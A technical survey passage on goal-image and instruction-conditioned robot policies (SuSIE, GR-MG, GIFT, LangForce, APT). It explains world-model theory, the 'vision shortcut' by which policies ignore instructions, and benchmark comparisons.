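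Moving a cube with a simulated arm was harder. LAGO beat the cloned policy over short distances, succeeding 85 per cent of the time against 70 per cent on the easiest level. On the hardest level it managed only 11 per cent against 40 per cent, even though a simple rule closed the gripper for it whenever the hand was near the cube. Barbeau and colleagues think the world model has trouble predicting the effects of grasping. The instructions in this test and in TwoRoom were also just coordinates in a sentence, such as "move the cube to position [x, y]", so the results show little about how well LAGO understands ordinary language.

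### Do capable policies learn a world model anyway?

V-JEPA 2-AC and LAGO have an explicit world model, while most of the policies in earlier sections go straight from observation and goal to action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that even an agent without an explicit world model must learn how the world works if it is to be good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

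Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, that the agent can observe it fully, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The agent's goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

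Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. From the agent's choices alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.09 of the truth for n = 50 and within 0.03 for n = 500. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities.

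The proof uses bets to recover a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose a push moves a cup into place with probability 0.8. The agent can aim for at most k successes in ten pushes or for more than k, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The probability of more than seven successes is 0.68, and the probability of more than eight is 0.38. A perfect agent therefore switches to "at most k" when k reaches 8, and dividing 8 by the ten pushes gives the probability of 0.8. Anyone can do this without examining the agent's network.

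Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to agents that can generalise to long tasks. If so, a multi-task policy without an explicit world model would still have to learn what such a model contains. But the theorem shows only that the information is present in the policy's choices, not that the policy uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. A goal image normally sets a single goal to be reached eventually, for which n is 1 and the formula gives no useful limit. It can't express "at most seven successes in ten pushes", and no robot policy described so far has been shown to act on such a request. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that these policies contain accurate world models.

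The main objection is that the required competence is unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an imperfect agent decides from the current state alone, no fixed δ below 1 can hold for goals of every length. Shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each subgoal has 37 per cent of the best possible chance of success after 100 subgoals, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

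This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires only a finite n and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. In an experiment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals. Lu and colleagues propose a more modest version, in which good performance on goals that depend on a particular transition shows that the agent has learned that transition. Under this version, a robot might have an accurate model of how drawers open and a poor one of how cloth folds.

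Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. The extension still requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the underlying world at all. For example, if every state looks the same, any action satisfies such a goal. Goal images refer only to what the agent observes, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of a world model an agent needs to reach them.

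## Generating a goal image from an instruction: SuSIE

SuSIE turns an instruction into an image, whereas LAGO turns it into predicted encodings and STEVE-1 into the embedding of a video clip. The user only has to type a sentence, yet the policy can learn entirely from goal images. A person can also look at the generated image to check what the robot is about to attempt.

SuSIE, short for "subgoal synthesis via image editing", comes from *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (Black, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2023). It treats a task as an edit to a photograph, since an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" describes how a picture of the table should change. Models that edit photographs from written requests already existed, and had been trained on far more images than any robot has recorded.

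### The image model and the policy

On a real robot, SuSIE repeats three steps:

1. The image-editing model takes the current camera picture and the instruction, and draws the scene as it should look about 12 steps later.
2. A goal-image policy acts towards that picture for 20 steps.
3. The camera takes a new picture, and the image model draws the next subgoal from it.

One subgoal image might show the gripper closed around the carrot, and a later one the carrot above the plate. The policy never receives the sentence, so it doesn't need to interpret the word "carrot", and the image model doesn't need to predict the commands that move the arm.

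The two parts train separately. If s_i is a frame of a recording, ℓ its instruction and a_i the recorded action, the image model maximises the first of these sums and the policy the second:

Σ log p_θ(s_j | s_i, ℓ), with j about 12 steps after i

Σ log π_φ(a_i | s_i, s_j), with j up to 20 steps after i

The second is hindsight relabelling restricted to nearby goals. Its longer range leaves some slack for subgoals that turn out to be further away than intended. Because neither sum needs an image, a sentence and an action all at once, each part can use recordings that the other can't:

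| Recordings | Image model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 captioned clips of people handling objects | Yes | No |
| 45,000 robot recordings with instructions | Yes | Yes |
| 15,000 robot recordings without instructions | No | Yes |

A clip of a hand lifting a cup shows how the scene should change, even though it contains no gripper commands. Adding human clips to the training data raised success from 30 to 50 per cent in one unfamiliar scene and from 80 to 88 per cent in another. The earlier training on internet images mattered more. When Black and colleagues started the image model from random weights, it made edits that didn't match the task, distorted objects or returned the picture unchanged.

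When trained without the human clips, the image model more often added background objects that weren't there, but the policy usually worked anyway. Black and colleagues infer that the policy attends mainly to the gripper and the object it has to move. It therefore seems to ignore much of the unnecessary detail in a subgoal image.

### Results in unfamiliar scenes

The CALVIN benchmark has four simulated environments with different desks, furniture positions and blocks. SuSIE trained on three of them and then attempted chains of five instructions in the fourth. The table shows how often each policy completed at least the given number of instructions. The language policy has the same architecture as SuSIE's policy but takes text instead of a goal image.

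| Policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULC | 43% | 14% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Language policy | 67% | 31% | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| SuSIE | 87% | 69% | 49% | 38% | 26% |

SuSIE completed all five instructions in 26 per cent of chains. It would have completed 50 per cent if each instruction had succeeded 87 per cent of the time regardless of what came before, so later instructions succeeded less often than the first. Carrying out earlier instructions may have left the desk in less familiar states. Some attempts may also have run out of time because, according to the paper, the 360-step limit covered the whole chain.

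The team tested nine tasks across three scenes on a real WidowX arm, with ten attempts per task. The last column gives the results for a policy that received a photograph of the finished task.

| Scene | Language policy | RT-2-X | SuSIE | True final image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 63% | 43% | 87% | 83% |
| Bell pepper, new background | 20% | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| New table, some new objects | 18% | 75% | 88% | 78% |

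RT-2-X is a language policy with 55 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 million robot recordings, compared with SuSIE's 60,000. On the new table, both nearly always interpreted the instruction correctly and failed mainly by missing or dropping objects, while the smaller language policy often reached for the wrong object. RT-2-X never succeeded with the plastic bell pepper, which tested control because it is light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper.

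SuSIE's lead over large language policies didn't last. In *GHIL-Glue*, Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) compared SuSIE with OpenVLA, the model OmniVLA starts from, on four other tasks with the same type of arm. SuSIE succeeded in 65 of 120 attempts and OpenVLA in 74, and SuSIE did not beat OpenVLA on any task.

### Why a drawn subgoal can beat a true final image

SuSIE did better on average than the policy given the true final image, even though that policy had no instruction to interpret and no risk of a badly drawn goal. This suggests that nearby targets help with control as well as interpretation. A subgoal image can show how to position the gripper around the pepper, which a photograph of the pepper in the bowl doesn't show.

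Most of the difference on the real robot comes from the pepper, where SuSIE succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and the other policy in 1. On the remaining seven tasks, the scores were 61 and 56 out of 70, too close to show much. The simulated results are stronger. Over four pairs of CALVIN tasks, SuSIE averaged 95 per cent and the policy given true final images averaged 66. The largest gap was in switching a small light on or off, where SuSIE scored 100 per cent and the other policy 36, perhaps because the finished scene differs from the starting one by only a few pixels.

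The two policies had the same architecture, but the one given final images was trained on goals as far ahead as the end of each recording, while SuSIE's was trained only on nearby ones. The experiment therefore supports the combination of nearby goals and a policy specialised in reaching them. Testing SuSIE's policy with real images from a few steps ahead would have shown how much errors in the generated images hurt its performance.

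A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC can also use generated subgoals. SuSIE doesn't check whether an action will bring the scene closer to the subgoal image. *PILOT* (2026) generates subgoal images from an instruction and uses a world model to score possible actions by how close they would bring the scene to those images.

### Keeping the instruction: GR-MG

SuSIE's policy does not receive the instruction, so it has no other statement of the goal when the generated image is wrong. In *GR-MG* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and the much larger model *π0.7* (2026), the policy receives both the instruction and the generated subgoal image.

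GR-MG can learn from partly labelled data. Its image model trains on captioned videos without actions. When a robot recording has no instruction, the policy receives a later frame as its goal and an empty string in place of the instruction. The policy then trains further on recordings with both instructions and actions.

The policy also estimates how much of the task it has finished, and the system adds this estimate to the image model's text prompt, for example "And 60% of the instruction has been completed." If a robot has to move an object back and forth, the same camera view can occur in both directions, so the view alone doesn't determine what should come next.

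Li and colleagues tested GR-MG in the same unseen CALVIN environment, and retrained it without each part:

| Version | Average instructions completed, out of 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|
| GR-MG | 4.04 | 64% |
| Without the progress estimate | 3.76 | 56% |
| Policy without text | 3.46 | 48% |
| Policy without goal image | 3.42 | 48% |

Text alone and images alone worked about equally well, and using both raised the average by roughly 0.6 instructions. The version of GR-MG without text still scored well above SuSIE's average of 2.69, so much of GR-MG's lead must come from other differences, such as pretraining its policy on first-person videos.

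With only a tenth of the labelled recordings, GR-MG completed an average of 3.11 instructions if it also trained on the unlabelled play data and 2.33 if it didn't. Without the play data, the generated pictures were mostly right, but the policy couldn't follow them accurately. Li and colleagues saw the same weakness when they taught a real robot eight new tasks with 30 demonstrations each. GR-MG could generate the right pictures, but the robot succeeded only 37.5 per cent of the time. Black and colleagues also report that the policy often limits SuSIE's performance, and SuSIE's image model has no information about what the policy can do.

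### When the picture is wrong

Errors in the generated subgoal images can compound over several cycles. Hatch and colleagues show a run in which SuSIE had to put a red bell pepper in a bowl. Partway through, the image model generated a plausible scene that didn't bring the pepper any closer to the bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped it. The model generates each subgoal from the scene the robot reached while following the last one, so one unhelpful image makes others more likely. Stronger classifier-free guidance, which STEVE-1 used to increase the goal's influence on its actions, did not solve this.

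A generated goal image can also show the right change but still mislead the policy through blur, odd colours or distorted shapes. During training, both the current view and the goal are real camera frames, so the policy isn't trained to handle these flaws.

*GHIL-Glue* adds a remedy for each problem. To avoid subgoals that show the wrong change, the system generates four to eight candidates, and a classifier picks the one most likely to advance the instruction. The classifier learns from real pairs of frames and from three kinds of false example, with the wrong instruction, the wrong goal image or the two frames in reverse order. Training often includes random crops and colour shifts, usually the same ones for the current view and the goal. To prepare the policy for visual flaws, Hatch and colleagues altered the two images separately, so the policy had to learn to match a scene with a goal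 of a different tint or brightness.

| Version of SuSIE | Average instructions completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Original, rerun | 2.94 |
| With the classifier | 2.96 |
| With separate image changes | 3.51 |
| With both | 3.69 |

The classifier had almost no effect until the training also included separate image changes. Choosing the right picture helps little if the policy can't handle how it looks, and the classifier itself has to assess flawed pictures. On the four real tasks, the classifier and the image changes together raised SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 out of 120, ten more than OpenVLA's.

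*ImageWAM* (2026) instead avoids misleading images by not generating any. It builds the policy itself on an image-editing model, so the robot benefits from what the model learned about how instructions change scenes.

### Judging pictures by the robot's success

Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tested whether the best general image editor also makes the best goal images. They kept each robot policy fixed and changed only the source of its goal images, comparing nine image generators on CALVIN. One of the policies was GR-MG's, which also receives the instruction. Their own method, SGE-Goal, is built here on FLUX.1 Kontext, an open image editor.

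| Source of goal image | Right object | Photorealism | Success, one step | Success, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True final image | – | – | 73.6% | – |
| SGE-Goal | 0.36 | 0.43 | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.35 | 0.69 | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| No image, instruction only | – | – | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| SuSIE | 0.23 | 0.00 | 55.8% | 1.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, unmodified | 0.13 | 0.40 | 50.3% | 2.6% |

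On single steps, the GR-MG policy did worse with goal images from SuSIE or the unmodified editor than with no image. This is more striking because the policy had never trained without a goal image, so its instruction-only score is probably too low. For the same reason, the large benefit of goal images over five steps is hard to trust. When Li and colleagues retrained GR-MG to work from text alone, it completed five instructions in a row 48 per cent of the time, though in a different test.

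The usual scores for image quality were a poor guide to success. GPT Image 1.5 came first on CALVIN in an existing benchmark for image editing, and Gemini 3 Pro Image came first on the team's own combined score. Across the generators, both scores had a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the policies' success, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Chatterjee and colleagues then examined 15 aspects of the pictures separately. For two policies, success had correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 with whether a picture changed the right object and put it in the right final state, but at most 0.25 with photorealism. Similarly, *WorldArena* (2026) found that the commercial video models with the best-looking output gained little on measures specific to robots.

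Getting the object and its destination right can't fully explain success, however. Gemini's pictures scored almost the same as SGE-Goal's on both, yet their success rate was ten points lower. Unwanted colour changes also correlated fairly strongly with success (0.59 to 0.87), which fits Hatch and colleagues' finding that policies are sensitive to such flaws. With only nine generators, rank correlations can't separate these causes well.

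The test was also unfair to SuSIE because each generator supplied only one picture per step, whereas SuSIE normally draws subgoals a short way ahead and replaces them often. With the released *GHIL-Glue* policy, SuSIE's pictures gave 6 per cent success on single steps, and true final images gave only 39 per cent. SuSIE with the improved policy completed the first instruction 95 per cent of the time in Hatch and colleagues' own test. For chains of steps, the generators apparently also had to edit their own previous picture instead of a new camera view, so errors accumulated in a way that SuSIE's normal cycle avoids.

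### Predicting positions before drawing

SGE-Goal generates the goal image in three stages. It marks where the object to be moved is now, predicts the area it will occupy afterwards, and then draws the image using both areas as guides. Training penalises changes outside these two areas. An ordinary image editor must predict the new position and the appearance together, and may leave the object where it was or alter the background.

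| Version | FLUX.1 Kontext | FLUX.2 klein |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| Without the predicted final area | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| Without either area | 50.7% | 60.0% |
| Unmodified editor | 50.3% | 52.0% |

These are success rates on single steps with GR-MG's policy. SGE-Goal had the advantage of training on about 22,000 CALVIN examples, but this training helped FLUX.1 Kontext little without the marked areas (third row). Predicting the final area helped most with both editors.

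Outside CALVIN, the advantage is less clear. In a simulation designed to predict the results of real WidowX arms, Gemini's goal images led to success in 12 of 96 attempts, compared with 10 and 8 for the two versions of SGE-Goal and 7 for SuSIE. Mistakes in SGE-Goal's early stages also carry through to the goal image. In one example, it marked a yellow pepper when the target was a yellow duck hidden in a box. In another, it placed a fork on a pot when the instruction said to put it to the left of the pot.

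Giving a policy an instruction along with a generated goal image can protect it from bad images, but can also hide how bad they are. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on CALVIN with either an instruction or a goal image, chosen at random. When the policy was given only an image, its success rate ranged from 16 to 36 per cent depending on the image generator. Adding an instruction narrowed the range to 45 to 49 per cent, because the policy largely ignored the image.

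### Adding goal images to a pretrained robot model: GIFT

The policies in SuSIE and GR-MG trained with goal images from the start. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, add them to existing vision-language-action models. An image editor draws the finished scene once, before the robot moves, which takes about four seconds. If F_g and F_t are the encoded features of the goal image and the current view, the model receives

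E_t = ZeroConv(Proj_g(F_g − F_t)) + Proj_o(F_t)

The two Proj layers convert the features into a common format. The ZeroConv layer's weights all start at zero, so at first the goal image has no effect and can't disturb what the model has already learned. The goal image's influence grows during one pass through the training data, while most of the original model stays frozen. Subtracting F_t leaves the difference between the goal and the current scene, much as ViNT and GRIF compare two images. Removing the subtraction lowered average success on four simulated WidowX tasks from 67.7 to 57.5 per cent.

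Fang and colleagues also varied where the picture came from. The stacking results are for the model CogACT, and the long-task results are for OpenVLA.

| Goal image | Stacking blocks | Long LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 15.0% | 53.7% |
| Drawn by SuSIE | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Drawn by GIFT's editor | 41.1% | 56.0% |
| True final image | 52.5% | 56.5% |

The models again did worse with a poor picture than with none. SuSIE's pictures were at a disadvantage here too, because GIFT keeps one picture for the whole task and SuSIE draws only the near future. The extra training may explain some of the gain over the original models, but it can't explain the differences between sources of pictures.

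Goal images helped one model more in unfamiliar scenes and helped two others less. On a simulated Google robot, they raised CogACT's average by 6.0 points under standard conditions and by 13.4 when the lighting, background and textures varied. Under varied conditions, the gain fell from 10.8 to 8.7 points for OpenVLA and from 10.4 to 7.2 for SpatialVLA. *CoT-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to produce visual goals, and its results are closer to CogACT's. Removing the goal-image objective from the first training stage lowered the score by 0.5 points on LIBERO and by 4.75 on LIBERO-Plus, which tests more visual variation. Goal images didn't make up for skills that a model lacked, though. OpenVLA never managed to put an apple in a drawer, with or without a goal image.

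Fang and colleagues then tested whether the picture could replace the instruction:

| Input to CogACT | Grasping | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera view and instruction | 80.8% | 15.0% |
| Camera view, instruction and goal image | 86.9% | 43.1% |
| Camera view and goal image | 0% | 0% |

The zeros reflect how CogACT was built. It had learned to act from a camera view and a sentence, and GIFT adds the goal image only as an adjustment to the camera features. Without the sentence, the frozen layers received a combination of inputs they had not been trained on. The few trainable layers didn't compensate, and fine-tuning became unstable.

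A policy trained only on goal images doesn't have this problem. SuSIE's policy never receives a sentence and succeeded in 71 of its 90 real attempts. The fine-tuned Octo, which had trained with each kind of goal separately, still succeeded 36 per cent of the time when given only a true final image.

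## When a robot model ignores its instruction

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, whether or not it uses the goal to do so. If every recording of a closed drawer comes with the instruction "open the drawer", the policy can predict the actions from the camera image alone, and after training it may open the drawer whatever the user types. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "vision shortcut".

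### How much an instruction can add

Let v be the camera picture, ℓ the instruction and a the recorded action. The entropy H(ℓ|v) is the average number of bits needed to identify the instruction for someone who already has the picture. It is zero if the picture settles the matter. The conditional mutual information I(a;ℓ|v) is the number of bits by which the instruction reduces the remaining uncertainty about the action. The two are related by

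I(a;ℓ|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

because the entropy being subtracted can't be negative. If the picture nearly determines the instruction, then the instruction adds almost nothing to what the picture already shows about the action.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, work out what this means for training. If H(ℓ|v) is at most ε, the lowest losses that a policy can reach with and without the instruction satisfy

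L_with ≤ L_without ≤ L_with + ε

In the earlier example, a cup is on the table to the left of the robot's hand and a plate is to the right. If the instruction in every recording is "pick up the cup" and the hand always moves left, H(ℓ|v) is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can predict the movement perfectly.

Now suppose half of the recordings of this scene have the instruction "pick up the plate", and the hand moves right in those. H(ℓ|v) is then 1 bit, and because the instruction determines the direction, I(a;ℓ|v) is also 1 bit.

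Even then, the policy needs that bit only once. After the hand has moved left, the next picture shows it closer to the cup, and the policy can continue without the instruction. Over a recording of 50 steps, ignoring the instruction adds an average of only 0.02 bits per step to the training loss, but on a real table the same policy goes to the wrong object half the time. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a policy uses its instruction.

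The inequality shows only that the data permit the shortcut, since a policy that uses the sentence fits the data at least as well. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly but without proof, that training from random weights favours the policy that ignores the sentence because it is simpler.

### Training without any instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how well a model performs with pictures alone. They trained a vision-language-action model with the instructions hidden, building on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. The first row is RoboCasa, a simulation in which a humanoid robot moves household objects. The other rows are the four parts of LIBERO.

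| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

With 50 attempts per RoboCasa task, the gap of about three points could be chance. It is also an average, and the difference varied by type of task. Without instructions, the model did slightly better on the six tasks involving a cabinet, drawer or microwave (54.0 per cent, against 50.3 with instructions) and much worse at moving objects off a plate (42.0 against 58.5).

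In three parts of LIBERO, each scene has only one task. In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and a score of 9.8 per cent is about what a policy would get by picking one of the ten at random.

For their third test, Lian and colleagues trained models with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The loss on the recorded actions was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these values comparable, but the first is about 60 per cent higher, so the instructions must have helped. They then ran the models in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings. The model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one trained with them succeeded 55.2 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that the model without instructions had learned to recognise tasks from cues such as the background,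 which the simulation changed.

These tests show what a policy can do without an instruction, so they don't establish that a normally trained model ignores the instruction it gets. In LIBERO Goal, the normally trained model clearly used its instruction.

### The LangForce remedy

LangForce adds a term to the training objective that rewards the policy when the instruction makes the recorded action more likely:

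log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

If the recorded action has a probability of 0.9 both with and without the instruction, the term is zero. If the probability is 0.9 with the instruction and 0.5 without it, the term is log 1.8, or about 0.59. (Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same ratio in STEVE-1, but only when the agent acts.)

To get both probabilities from one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens to its input and let only those tokens pass information to the part that generates movements. The tokens come before the instruction in one pass, so they can use only the picture, and after it in the other, so they can use both the picture and the instruction. The robot uses only the second pass, so the method doesn't slow it down.

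| Test | Ordinary model | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, 4 tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, four vegetables | 71 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Real robot, block in an unseen colour | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Better use of instructions explains only part of these gains. On SimplerEnv, the extra tokens alone raised success to 57.5 per cent, and the two passes without the ratio term raised it to 61.3, so the ratio term accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. In RoboCasa, LangForce raised success at placing a bottle in a cabinet from 46 to 72 per cent, but the model trained without instructions had reached 70.

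The published loss also doesn't match the theory. It estimates p(ℓ|a,v) from tokens in the first pass, which depend only on the picture. These tokens can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the picture, so it isn't clear why the term helps.

Lian and colleagues regard better data as the more fundamental solution, and recommend recording several tasks in the same scene. Much existing data lacks this variety, and collecting it again would be expensive. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) focuses on the model instead. It traces the shortcut to the network's early layers, where visual features shift the action towards the familiar task, and introduces "task scrubbing" to make the model attend more to language.

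### Altering the instruction

Another way to test a trained model is to change the instruction while keeping the image the same. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) did this in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a robot model from NVIDIA, on 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks. They altered each instruction in five ways: substituting a synonym, using a more general word such as "fruit" for "apple", reversing a direction, naming an object absent from the scene, and removing the text. They then copied internal values, one layer at a time, from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how this changed the error in the predicted movement.

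Both models responded strongly to reversed directions and missing text. They responded weakly to synonyms and general words, which is desirable, but also to instructions that named absent objects. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

The mutual-information argument predicts the weak response to absent objects, because the task can mostly be inferred from these scenes. Lian and colleagues' model completed 86 per cent of the long tasks without instructions. The strong response to missing text shows that the two models still depend on having a sentence. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original recording and never ran the altered instructions on a real or simulated robot, so their results show that the words affect the movement but not whether the effect is correct. Most of the results also rely on a fast approximation, which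 agreed closely with exact measurements for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

Even when a policy responds correctly to a direction, its response can depend on the picture. *LA4VLA* (2026) tested 100 cases in which the instruction gave a direction. The policy seemed to follow the instructions when each came with its usual picture, but with a different picture of the same scene, it no longer reliably distinguished one direction from another.

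Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA on prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". They used the LIBERO Goal scene, where only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks. OpenVLA completed 78 per cent of the tasks it was asked to do. When told not to do a task, it did that task in 79 per cent of attempts and completed no task in the other 21 per cent.

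The word "not" had no detectable effect on which task the robot did, although a simple classifier could detect it from the network's internal values, perfectly at layer 4 and with 76 per cent accuracy at layer 28. None of the ten instructions used to fine-tune OpenVLA contained a negation, so the model had no examples of what the word should change. The test covers one model in one simulated scene, but it is a good reason to enforce a safety rule outside the instruction.

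OpenVLA also performed poorly when a new instruction replaced the first one partway through. It followed the new instruction in 35 per cent of 285 attempts. In most of the others it completed neither task.

### When the instruction overrides the camera

A policy can also learn the opposite shortcut, relying on the instruction instead of the picture to locate an object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on LIBERO tasks where each requested object had always stood in the same place during training. The policy could therefore predict where to reach from the object's name, without finding the object in the picture.

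In one test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. In a second test, they left a familiar scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

| Model | Object moved: its old place | New request: the scene's usual target | New request: the named object's old place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
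| TurboVLA | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 83.5% | 15% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% |

In the first test, a robot that returns to the old place may be following either the familiar scene or the familiar name. In the second test, which separates these two shortcuts, the first three models mostly went where the scene's usual task would take them, while the three π models mostly went where the named object used to be, although something else now stood there.

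π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, and Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason inside the network. An instruction can affect its movements along two paths. The part that generates movements can read the words directly, or it can read image features that have already combined with the words. Blocking each path in turn, over 200 attempts with moved objects, gave these counts:

| Version of π0.5 | Reached the moved object |
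|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Path through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct path blocked | 64 |

(The counts exclude cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place.) So π0.5 could locate the object, and this information influenced the arm, but the direct path usually sent the arm back to the object's old place. Blocking the direct path made little difference when the objects were in their usual places; the robot still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts.

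Like NoMaD, π0.5 generates movements by adjusting random numbers in several steps. If v here is the adjustment at one step, v_g the part that depends on the path through the image and v_d the part that depends on the direct path, Zhang and colleagues replace v with

v + 5v_g − v_d

This method needs no further training. On LIBERO's object tasks with moved objects, it raised the success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, while the rate on the original tasks fell only from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. It didn't help with every object. The network showed little sign of connecting the name of a bottle of barbecue sauce to the right part of the picture, so there was nothing useful to amplify.

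Classifier-free guidance strengthens the whole instruction, so it strengthens both paths. With a method of this kind, π0.5 reached the moved soup tin in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21 without it. The robot mostly went to the butter, which was where the soup had been.

### APT: movement first, language second

Xu and colleagues treat the problem as one of training order. They write the policy as

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ π_p(a|v) × L(ℓ|v,a)

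where π_p is a prior that gives the probability of each movement from the picture alone, and L is how well the instruction fits that movement. In the scene with the cup and the plate, suppose that the prior gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each, and that "pick up the plate" fits a movement to the right nine times as well as one to the left. The policy then moves right with a probability of 0.9. If the training data contained mostly cups and the prior for left were 0.95, the same instruction would raise the probability of moving right only to 0.32.

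APT never calculates these factors separately. It trains in two stages:

1. A small network learns to predict movements from image features supplied by a frozen vision-language model, with no instructions.
2. Xu and colleagues insert new layers between the trained ones, let the instructions in, and train everything together.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, froze the first network in the second stage, whereas APT continues to train it.

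APT first trains a policy that ignores language. Xu and colleagues argue that if a network starts with random weights and learns movement and language together, it drifts towards the shortcut of ignoring the words and sends back corrections that damage the vision-language model. A network that can already predict movements from pictures, they argue, can improve only by using the words. But their own inequality still applies in the second stage, where the words can lower the loss by at most ε, so the case for APT rests on its experiments.

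In a simulated pick-and-place test, adding the first stage raised the success rate from 56 to 84 per cent with unseen objects, and from 34 to 58 per cent when the surroundings were also new. On a real robot, with unseen objects, containers and surroundings, APT succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16. APT could also carry out two tasks from a single prompt, whereas π0.5 tended to continue with the first task and put everything in the storage box.

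The evidence from LIBERO-PRO is contradictory. This harder version of LIBERO either moves the objects or changes which object the instruction names. The table shows average success over the three parts that both teams tested.

| Tested by | Model | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | APT | 32% | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | π0.5 | 25% | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | LangForce | 8% | 23% |
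| Zhang and colleagues | APT | 19% | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | π0.5 | 32% | 30% |

In Zhang and colleagues' test, APT scored barely above π0.5 on changed instructions and well below it on moved objects. The teams may have used different trained versions of the models. LangForce scored low on moved objects, which suggests that a method can make a policy rely so heavily on the instruction that it adapts less well to what the camera shows.

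### Why relabelled goal images are safer

A person may write the same instruction for every recording of a scene, but a relabelled goal image comes from the recording itself. Suppose two recordings start from the same picture and are both labelled "tidy the table". In one, the hand moves left and takes the cup away, and in the other it moves right and takes the plate. The shared instruction doesn't help a model predict which way to move first, but the last frame is enough to predict it because it shows which object is gone.

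Relabelling also pairs each moment with many goals. A frame from a few steps ahead is especially informative because it shows where the hand went next. A policy such as SuSIE's, which trains with nearby frames as goals, would predict actions much less accurately if it ignored them. Lian and colleagues suggest models that predict a future picture and then work out the action may avoid the vision shortcut for a similar reason, but they tested only instructions.

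This protection depends on people having done different things in similar situations. A goal image can add at most H(a|v) bits of information about the action, where H(a|v) is the uncertainty about the action a given the robot's current view v. If operators always open the same drawer in the same way, H(a|v) is close to zero and the policy can ignore its goal image too.

A goal image from several minutes later is also easier to ignore, since it may reveal little about the current movement. The network must also be able to extract the information from the image. An early version of ViNT, which encoded the goal image by itself, often ignored it.

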